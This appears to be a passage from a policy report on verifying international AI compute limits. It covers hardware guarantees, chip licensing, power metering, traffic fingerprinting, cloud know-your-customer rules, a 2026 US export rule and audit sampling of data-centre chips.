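With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, hardware rather than the operator would count the computation. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects both from interference. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure also holds the chip's memory and may contain several chips.

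1. The parties agree on a rule, such as a ceiling on the operations in one run, and sign a program that checks it. The guarantee processor accepts only programs with the required signatures.
2. The processor observes the data going to and from the chip. It may also repeat a small share of the arithmetic to confirm that the chip is doing what its instructions say.
3. Guarantee processors in different machines exchange encrypted messages, so that they can add up the whole run without counting anything twice.
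4. The processor signs a certificate that the run obeyed the rule. The verifier sees the certificate but not the model or its training data.

Repeating the arithmetic need not take much computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could recheck the work of one unit. To guard against a hidden weakness in the guarantee processor, a machine could use three from different manufacturers and compare their answers.

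The best place for the guarantee processor is inside the AI chip, but putting it there takes longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs will take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips will remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins work. This is optimistic for host states, because an H100 will do as much arithmetic in 2034 as it does today, and a chip too old for frontier development can still reach a fixed threshold.

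The processor could instead be added to existing machines, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to the network. Amazon already uses its own version of this card in some Nvidia systems, so substitution is possible. But a technician would have to visit every server, and an added part is easier to disconnect than a built-in one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the Global Compute Pause Button, acknowledges that FlexHEG remains largely a concept. One prototype exists, based on power measurements. The enclosure is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne know of only four devices on sale that hold the highest American rating for physical security, and these protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out a great deal of heat.

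A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to check past computation. To enforce a promise about future computation, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when the seal is broken, because the operator could otherwise carry on. FlexHEG could replace most of the expert work of reading logs, leaving inspectors to examine a sample of seals and look for chips without guarantee processors.

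### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing body signs it together with an allowance of use. The chip checks the signature against a key stored in its permanent memory, then counts down the allowance as it computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down. The licence is a short file, so it can reach a chip without an internet connection.

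Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads up to 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another version, from the research organisation RAND, would limit an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. This version resembles an Intel product that already unlocks processor features for payment. Petrie and Aarne think that a firmware update might add licensing to existing chips, with the maker's help, but an attacker with physical access could defeat it. For example, a well-timed disturbance in a chip's voltage while it checks a signature can make it accept unauthorised firmware.

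For a host state without inspectors, the main advantage of chip licensing is that a licensing body can stop an uncooperative operator's chips without anyone entering the building. It does this by withholding the next licence until it gets the evidence it asked for. A location check or a counter only raises an alarm, which someone has to investigate. Who should hold the power to stop chips in another country's data centres is a separate and difficult question. Inspectors would still have to check for altered chips, though they could go less often.

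A limit on each chip does not by itself limit a training run. If each H100 had an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, which lasts about 29 days at 40% utilisation, ten thousand H100s working together could perform a 10^25 FLOP training run without breaking any licence. The licensing body therefore has to know how many chips can work together.

### Limits on traffic between chips

One way to limit the size of a group of chips is to limit how fast they can exchange data with chips outside the group. In the "fixed set" design that Ansari describes, chips communicate at full speed within an authorised group and much more slowly with chips outside it. One proposal sets the outside limit at 1 gigabyte per second. No chip has such a limit yet, and Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative. Limits on the network equipment around the chips are closer to being ready, but someone has to inspect the cabling.

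Better training methods are making the proposed limit on chip bandwidth less effective. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. At two bytes per weight, a model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, which a chip at the limit could send in 20 seconds. One training run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes, so a 20-second transfer would have added less than 1% to the time. The limit would slow larger models more, since a model with a trillion weights would take more than half an hour to send from one chip, but an operator could spread the transfer over many chips.

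### Measuring electricity

One advantage of a power meter is that its readings need not pass through anything the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier using only the pattern of current separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

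One probe per chip would be impractical at a large site, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the method to need continuous on-site monitoring. A meter on the supply to a whole building is much easier to guard. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

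Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding training. Only varying the amount of work in each training step was effective, because it makes the rhythm less regular. The strongest form of this hid 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught 87% of the runs. The strongest form also made training less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93% more compute. With that overhead, 3,200 H100s would need about 174 days instead of 90 to match a 10^25 FLOP run.

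This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the power readings came from a simulated data centre and the 93% figure from a very small model. Some legitimate work, such as processing questions in large batches, also has a regular rhythm. An operator could also smooth out the load by putting batteries between the meter and the chips, and might have good reason to, since sudden swings strain the grid. The verifier would then need someone who could trace the wiring to find the batteries, and a second meter behind them.

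Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. The energy an operation uses depends on the length of the numbers, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work in an energy-saving way and use the saved energy for hidden work, while the total on the meter looks normal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much these factors change energy use on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. They calculated that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers than the declared work.

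If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9% at best. For a site with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of a year's peak capacity is about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the EU threshold of 10^25. At a site with fewer than about 5,400 H100s, the same margin would be too small to reach the threshold in a year. These calculations assume that the A100 result carries over to the H100. They suggest that power measurement suits smaller sites best, and that the verifier needs declared work to compare the measurements with.

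### Fingerprinting traffic at the outside link

A hidden run is of little use if its results cannot leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The device overwrites the parts of each message, such as certain address numbers, where the operator could hide a signal. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
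2. It computes a fingerprint of each message's content and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier, while the operator keeps the content.
3. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. The operator sends the matching content to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the fingerprint comes out the same.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor, because each supplies its own. Passive glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check the other's output but not change it. Both sides jointly generate the random numbers used for overwriting, which prevents either from choosing them to send a message.

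The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues say a small team could build a demonstration within a few months. The only speed they measured, about 39 megabits per second, comes from a Python simulation. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Storage is affordable. A site with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take roughly €22.5 million of hard drives.

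A more serious weakness is that AI models do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a computation, so the check has to allow small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips at full load could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leak, and some developers already use it.

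The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables, so someone has to watch for other cables, radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. Fingerprinting therefore requires more local work than the other methods, though guards and cameras could do much of it.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

Under compute accounting, an operator hiding a run has to fill the gap in its record with work that never happened. A verifier can expose the false entries by rerunning a sample of the recorded work. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10^25 FLOP run could take as little as 3% of the year's chip-hours. If the verifier reran 100 random pieces of the record, each covering the same number of chip-hours, it would have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one false piece.

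For training, the operator regularly saves the model's weights and records which data came next. The verifier starts from one saved copy, reruns the training up to the next, and compares the result with that copy. The verifier has to look for false records and for real jobs whose declared time is longer than necessary. If a job could have finished in 90 hours and the operator declares 100, ten hours are free for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the fastest possible speed of a declared job as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool the rerun.

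The re-run can take place outside the host state. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where no party can see another's data. During normal operation, equipment at the operator's site records cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that tie the operator to specific data without revealing it. The operator later sends the data to the neutral centre, which checks it against the commitments, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

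The commitments could come from the confidential computing features in recent chips or from new network equipment. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and deploy some devices outside the chip in as little as several months, though the cost of the network equipment at scale is unknown.

A neutral centre would help a host state without technical staff, since the experts could work in one place and serve many countries. But Harack and colleagues assume that the parties have inspected all the hardware at the operator's site and monitor it continuously afterwards. If the operator can run chips outside the commitment system, the centre will receive a consistent record that covers only part of the work.

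### Hardware and people together

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification because each method has gaps: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers rules on using thousands of chips for months at a time. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, but for now the network taps and sensors are probably as easy to evade as the chip features. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.

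The layers have different weak points in a state without inspectors. Foreign technicians have to enter the site to fit sensors and network taps, and interviewers need access to staff. Intelligence agencies can work without the host's help, but other parties may have trouble checking what they report. A practical order would start with licensing new chips and installing a power meter at each declared site, which together need a few visits, and add re-running once a trusted centre exists. The table assumes an operator that would cheat if it could.

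| Method | Equipment to install | Readiness | Work left on site | Effect on local inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters and classifiers | None for honest operators; protected readings for others | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term otherwise | Check that nobody has altered the chips or their readings | Replaces it only for trusted operators |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | New chips, or a processor and enclosure for each existing chip or group | Requires research and development | Fit the parts, examine a sample of seals, look for chips without them | Reduces it |
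| Expiring licences | New chips or firmware | Requires research and development | Check a sample of chips for tampering | Reduces it; refusal needs no visit |
| Bandwidth limits | New chips or restricted network equipment | Speculative in chips; near-term in networks | Inspect cabling and groups of chips | Reduces it slightly |
| Power meters | Meter on each supply, sometimes also behind batteries | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Install and guard meters, trace wiring | Reduces it, mainly at smaller sites |
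| Traffic fingerprinting | Device on every outside link | Design and simulation only | Watch continuously for other ways out | Adds to it |
| Re-running declared work | Logging at the site, trusted centre elsewhere | Requires research and development | Confirm that the log covers every chip | Moves the expert work elsewhere |

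## Making cloud providers check their customers

A company that rents out chips already keeps many of the records a verifier would want. To bill a customer, it has to know who they are, which chips they used and for how many hours. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks turn these billing records into evidence. The provider's staff do the work, so the host state needs no inspectors, but the evidence is reliable only if the provider is honest.

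In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that providers could probably use such records to estimate how much compute a job consumed and whether it was large-scale training or inference. Providers cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues cite the precedent of airlines, which must by law keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

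### The steps of a KYC scheme

The most detailed proposal is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It recommends that the US government require American providers to run the scheme, but only for customers near a compute threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. The customer gives its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors.
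2. The customer names its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. Under the American definition that Egan and Heim use, these are people with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.
3. The provider checks the answers against company registers and lists of restricted parties.
4. The customer states what it wants the compute for. If it plans to sublet the chips, the provider looks into the subtenants too.
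5. The provider keeps a running total of the customer's chip-hours and converts it into FLOP.
6. The provider gets a warning when the total reaches set levels, such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
7. If the customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider cuts off access.
8. The provider reports the customer to the government if it fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unexplained funding, ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need.

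Suppose a customer rents 3,200 H100s near Kuala Lumpur for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. The 50% warning would come on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72, which leaves 18 days to finish the checks. The provider would usually know about the order much earlier, because customers who want thousands of chips have to reserve them in advance and negotiate the price with a sales team.

The running total is a rough measure. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final training run, because developers experiment first. A customer could therefore rent enough hours to pass 10^25 FLOP and end up with a model well below the threshold. The total can also be too low. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation and the customer achieves 60%, the customer needs only 4.6 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, instead of 6.9 million, and finishes its run before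 the 80% warning.

A customer's stated purpose is harder to check because providers promise privacy, and some sell confidential computing that prevents even their own staff from seeing the data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips networked, which tends to differ between training and inference. Avellar suggests comparing the declared use with public records of the customer's business. If a small property company asks for 3,000 tightly linked H100s, for example, the provider should ask more questions.

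Avellar proposed this comparison mainly for companies that export chips, and warned that an exporter's KYC checks cannot serve as continuous monitoring. A cloud provider is better placed than an exporter because it continues to see the customer's usage and can switch off the chips.

### From a proposal to an American rule

For years, American export law did not cover rented compute. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying cloud computing capacity fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent thousands of them in another country.

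The first American attempt at customer checks was meant to combat hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who was opening accounts. Egan and Heim proposed adding stricter checks above a compute threshold, and Executive Order 14110 moved in that direction in October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The rule would not have covered American customers. The department does not appear to have issued a final version, and the reporting requirement lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order.

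KYC came back in January, when a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) allowed licences for some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient used "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Ten months later, BIS extended its controls to rented compute worldwide.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It contains two separate licence requirements.

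| | Remote access | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere in the world | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Supplying chips to a data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from restricted countries | Exporting advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them there |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

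The restricted countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, a list of states under American arms embargoes that includes China. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect supply, including through a reseller that rents chips from the data centre and passes them on.

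The remote-access requirement depends on what the supplier knows. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. Data centres and chip exporters are therefore expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. This is in effect a know-your-customer duty, but a narrower one than Egan and Heim proposed, because it covers where customers come from, not what they train. A Brazilian company could run 10^26 FLOP in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without triggering the requirement.

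Morrison Foerster explains that sites count together toward the 12,000,000 TPP limit as "linked data centers" if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A change of use also needs a licence, for example when an operator that bought its chips for a local bank later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit. This applies even if the operator acquired the chips second-hand. Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the usual exception for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

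Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. In the five countries, American companies don't need a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That exclusion appears to cover only the country requirement, so an American company's site in Johor would still need a licence to supply a Chinese customer above the limit.

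The rule limits how much computing capacity a customer can rent at once, but not how much it uses over time. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for two years without a licence and accumulate about 13 million H100-hours, nearly twice what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. The exemption for recommender systems is another weak point because developers train them on the same chips as other models. A provider would have to find out whether an exempt customer was training something else.

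### How the rule binds operators abroad

American export law still applies to advanced chips after they are sold abroad, and moving them or changing their use there can require permission. An operator in Johor that wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer therefore has to apply to Washington. The Malaysian government doesn't need to pass a law or send an inspector.

The United States cannot police data centres abroad, but it can cut off their future supplies. Its main tool is the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. On 24 November BIS added Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing processors featured in the smuggling estimates, and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Malaysia then told data centre operators not to host, lease space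 to or serve the seven companies. BIS has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

Lenders also add pressure, and a bank that asks for proof of compliance before lending does some of the regulator's work. Mustaffa quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, who expects funding to be hard to find for projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

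Like Nvidia's tracking requirement, this threat works best on operators that plan to buy more chips. BIS can also punish only the violations it finds out about, and it relies on the provider's records, informants and other companies' reports to find them. The November rule gives the operator a strong reason to check its customers, but no outsider routinely verifies its compliance.

### What the industry disputes

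The "interim final" rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP limit and on the way linked sites are added together. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so a company with ten small data centres may have to treat them as a single site, or separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

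Morrison Foerster says several statements in the rule about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely are "contestable." An operator accused over such a deployment could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which put cloud services outside the export rules.

BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that no earlier BIS rule had come from outside the agency in this way. This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not draft.

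The commercial stakes explain much of the opposition. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously, said that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, but it suggests that many operators were counting on Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister nevertheless told operators to comply with the rules.

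### Splitting a run among providers

A customer that knows the warning level can avoid it by splitting a run among several providers. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million H100-hours. Suppose every provider gets a warning when a customer reaches a quarter of that, or about 1.75 million hours. The customer could rent 1.4 million hours from each of five providers by using about 650 H100s at each for 90 days. None of the providers would get a warning, even if all five kept accurate records.

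Lowering the warning level makes this harder, but it also brings in many more ordinary customers.

| Warning level | H100s rented for 90 days that would trigger it | Providers needed to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,560 | 2 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 3 |
| 25% | 800 | 5 |
| 10% | 320 | 11 |
| 1% | 32 | 101 |

The five-way split could also get around the November rule. The 650 H100s at each site come to about 10.3 million TPP, below the 12 million limit. If the customer were Chinese and the sites belonged to unrelated operators with no other Chinese customers, no operator would need a licence for its site alone. BIS might treat the five sites as linked data centres because the customer had connected them over the internet. But each operator sees only its own site and may have no reason to suspect a link.

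Because links between sites are slow, five groups of 650 may need more hours than the table assumes. Slow links affect reinforcement learning less, because separate sites can each produce attempts at a task and send back only the results.

Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall near the threshold because most would use either very little compute or far more than that. This was reasonable in 2023, when only a handful of models would have qualified, but it's less convincing now that Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The expectation also doesn't account for customers trying to hide, who will keep their usage just below a published threshold.

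### What shared reporting would fix

If all five providers reported to one office, its staff could add the five entries of 1.4 million hours and see a total of 7 million. Each provider would have to report any customer whose usage exceeded a floor, which could be far below the threshold for an investigation. If the floor were 1% of that threshold, a customer would need at least 101 providers to keep a run above the threshold entirely out of the reports.

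The addition works only if the office can tell that the five customers have the same owner. Someone who sets up five companies can give five names and five tax numbers, so the office must also match the reports by beneficial owner. A nominee, a person who poses as the owner for a fee, would defeat that check too unless someone investigated.

Providers are also competitors, and American antitrust law may restrict what they tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim note that US officials have said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and suggest that Congress could protect compute reports in the same way. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to identify a shared customer and then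 ask that customer what it is doing.

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the US Commerce Department to run the American scheme. It would cover most large cloud companies and could use BIS's power over chip supplies to make others cooperate. A provider in Nairobi or Jakarta would have less reason to accept the scheme, since it would be giving lists of local customers to a foreign government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let either governments or an international body require KYC, and would have regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings, which a small state could not do alone.

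For host states without technical staff, an international office looks like the better choice. It could receive coded customer identifiers and hours from every provider and ask for names only when a combined total passed the warning level, which would limit how much commercial information it held. The office would still need funding, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to places with looser oversight unless many countries join. A provider in a country outside the scheme could openly offer the missing hours.

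### The banking precedent

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the rules that require banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. Few US banks complied with the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. The United States had plenty of officials and courts at the time, so a country that lacks them could hardly expect better compliance with a rule it doesn't enforce.

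Bank customers have also split transactions to avoid reports. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began dividing larger sums among accounts and days. Congress made it a crime to split transactions for this purpose, whatever the source of the money. A compute rule could do the same. Investigators would then need to prove only that a customer had divided its rentals to avoid a report, not what it had trained.

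There is less evidence on how customer checks work in countries with weak regulators, but one large experiment is encouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients and emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries, asking each to set up a company for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in poorer countries were at least as likely to ask for it as those in rich ones, and American firms were among the least likely. Private companies can therefore follow an international rule in a country whose government has little capacity. But the experiment tested only whether firms asked for documents, and a cloud provider that wants to please a large customer can collect documents without reading them.

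In banking, international pressure partly makes up for weak national safeguards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards. It asks its members to apply extra checks to customers from those countries, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Foreign banks do this work, and the listed country does not have to cooperate. A similar list for compute could prompt chip makers and cloud companies to look harder at orders from countries with no reporting.

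Banks, however, face more constant pressure than data centres. A bank in a small country needs accounts at foreign banks every day to make payments in dollars, and losing them can cripple it within weeks. A data centre that loses its supplier keeps its chips, which will run for years, so its operator could complete four 90-day runs in a year without buying another chip.

FATF sets standards but doesn't collect reports. National financial intelligence units do that, and 166 of them exchange information through the Egmont Group. A compute scheme built the same way would need a unit in every host state, and the states that lack inspectors would probably lack such a unit too. This is another reason to send reports straight to an international office.

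Shell companies remain a problem even for rich countries. Egan and Heim hoped that an American register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make the people behind them easier to identify. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register. A provider in Kenya checking an American customer could therefore find out less about its owners than Egan and Heim expected.

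Cost should be a smaller obstacle than in banking, where compliance cost an estimated $274 billion worldwide in 2022. Banks check hundreds of millions of ordinary people, while a compute scheme would cover customers that spend millions of dollars. Those customers' payments also go through banks, so a verifier with access to both the provider's and the bank's records could find discrepancies without on-site inspections. For example, the provider might record 200,000 H100-hours for a customer that paid for a million.

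### Providers that American rules cannot reach

The November rule depends on the United States being able to withhold chips. A data centre that runs on Huawei chips does not need American permission for its next order, and a Chinese cloud company operating in China has no reason to report its customers to the US government. Owners of smuggled chips have already broken the export rules and will not apply for a licence to rent them out. Customer checks will find little among these operators until someone has found the chips.

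A company that uses its own chips poses another problem because it is both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues would count such companies as compute providers, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal. The company would keep the same records for its research division as for a paying customer.

State-owned clouds are the hardest case. If one ministry owns the data centre, a state laboratory rents it and another ministry receives the reports, the same government controls every record. The beneficial-owner check would correctly identify the state as the customer's owner, but that is already public. The government could hide a run by billing the hours to a state railway or weather service, and the railway would confirm the false record. A foreign verifier that relied on KYC alone would find nothing wrong.

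Some checks would still work. The hours billed to all customers plus idle hours must equal the hours the installed chips could supply, and a power meter could show whether machines recorded as idle really were. The verifier could also ask a supposed customer what it did with the compute. A weather service that had used 7 million H100-hours should have forecasts or a trained model to show for them. But someone independent of that government has to count the chips, compare the records and visit the weather service.

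## Using outside auditors in place of state inspectors

A provider's billing records and a chip's signed report are more convincing when somebody has compared them with the machines. If the host state has no inspectors, an outside auditor could do this. The auditor would be a specialist from a private firm who checks the operator's claims and reports to the verifier. Companies already hire auditors to check their accounts, and from 2028 Illinois will require AI developers to hire auditors too. An auditor still needs the state's permission to enter, but the state can grant it without having engineers of its own.

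### What happens on a visit

Suppose a site near Kuala Lumpur has declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight. An audit could run as follows.

1. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory giving each chip's model, serial number, identity and rack position. The auditor compares it with the seller's records.
2. On arrival, the auditor asks the operator to stop moving equipment, and counts the servers in every room, including the storerooms.
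3. The auditor picks servers from the inventory at random. The auditor and the operator each supply a random number and a program combines them, so neither can steer the choice.
4. The auditor opens each chosen server, counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with the inventory.
5. The auditor unplugs the server from the network, connects a laptop, and asks each chip to sign a fresh random number. With the network cables out, it is much harder for a chip in another building to supply the reply.
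6. The auditor compares the seals from the last visit with photographs of them, and fits new ones to every case opened.
7. The auditor copies the records of power use, repairs, shipments and customers' hours, and looks for contradictions. A server that spent March in the repair shop should not have billed anyone for March.
8. The operator and the verifier receive the same report. It lists the servers checked, every discrepancy, and any room the auditor could not enter.

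At half an hour per server, two people could check about 60 servers in two days.

Honest operators will have discrepancies too, because chips fail, technicians swap them and inventories fall out of date. If, for innocent reasons, 1% of the chips are not in their listed locations, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor therefore has to follow up, for instance by asking for the maker's receipt for a returned chip, before reporting anything as missing.

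### How many chips to check

Let N be the number of chips declared, d the number missing and n the number the auditor checks. Any one missing chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the verifier wants a chance P of finding at least one, the auditor has to check

n ≈ N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

A chip counts as missing if its slot is empty or holds something other than the declared chip. The table uses 10,000 declared H100s and a 95% chance of detection. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to reach the EU's threshold at 40% utilisation.

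| Chips missing | Chips to check | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 10 | 90 days |
| 500 | 60 | 19 months |
| 320 | 93 | 2.5 years |
| 50 | 580 | 16 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | 790 years |

The formula slightly overestimates the work when a large share is missing (for 3,200 chips the exact answer is 8). An approximation for 95% is 3N/d.

The number of checks needed depends on how large a diversion the verifier is willing to overlook. Finding one big enough for a quick run of 10^25 FLOP takes an hour or two. Enforcing the draft superintelligence agreement's training ban, which someone could violate with 320 H100s in 90 days, would take about 93 checks. Finding 16 missing H100s, the threshold for monitoring under that agreement, takes about 1,700 checks.

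An operator could try to avoid detection by taking fewer chips from each of several sites, but checks across all the sites could still reveal the diversion. If 500 chips are missing from each of seven sites with 10,000 each, ten checks at one site have only a 40% chance of finding a missing chip. Ten checks at each of the seven sites together have a 97% chance, provided that one verifier sees every report.

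To find declared chips that are missing, the auditor has to draw the sample from the list, because a sample chosen by walking along the racks can include only servers that are there. Walking the racks is useful for finding undeclared chips, because the auditor can pick a machine and check whether it is on the list.

### Sampling whole servers

The formula assumes that the auditor draws chips one at a time. In practice, opening a server exposes eight chips, so it makes sense to check them all. How much checking the other seven adds depends on how the chips went missing.

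Suppose 500 chips are missing from a site that had 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers. If the operator removed one chip from each of 500 servers, an auditor who checks every chip in six randomly chosen servers has a 95% chance of finding a gap. If the operator removed whole servers, only 63 are affected, and the auditor has to check about 57 for the same chance. Smugglers generally want working servers, so the auditor should plan for 57. Sampling 60 individual chips would mean opening about as many servers, so checking every chip in each one adds little work and also catches an operator who removes chips singly.

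It would be a mistake to count those 57 servers as 456 independent checks. The formula would then give a 95% chance of noticing a loss of only 64 chips, but if those chips made up eight whole servers, the real chance would be about 31%.

### What the smuggling prosecutions show

Checking more servers does not help an auditor who cannot tell a real server from a fake. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting its products to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

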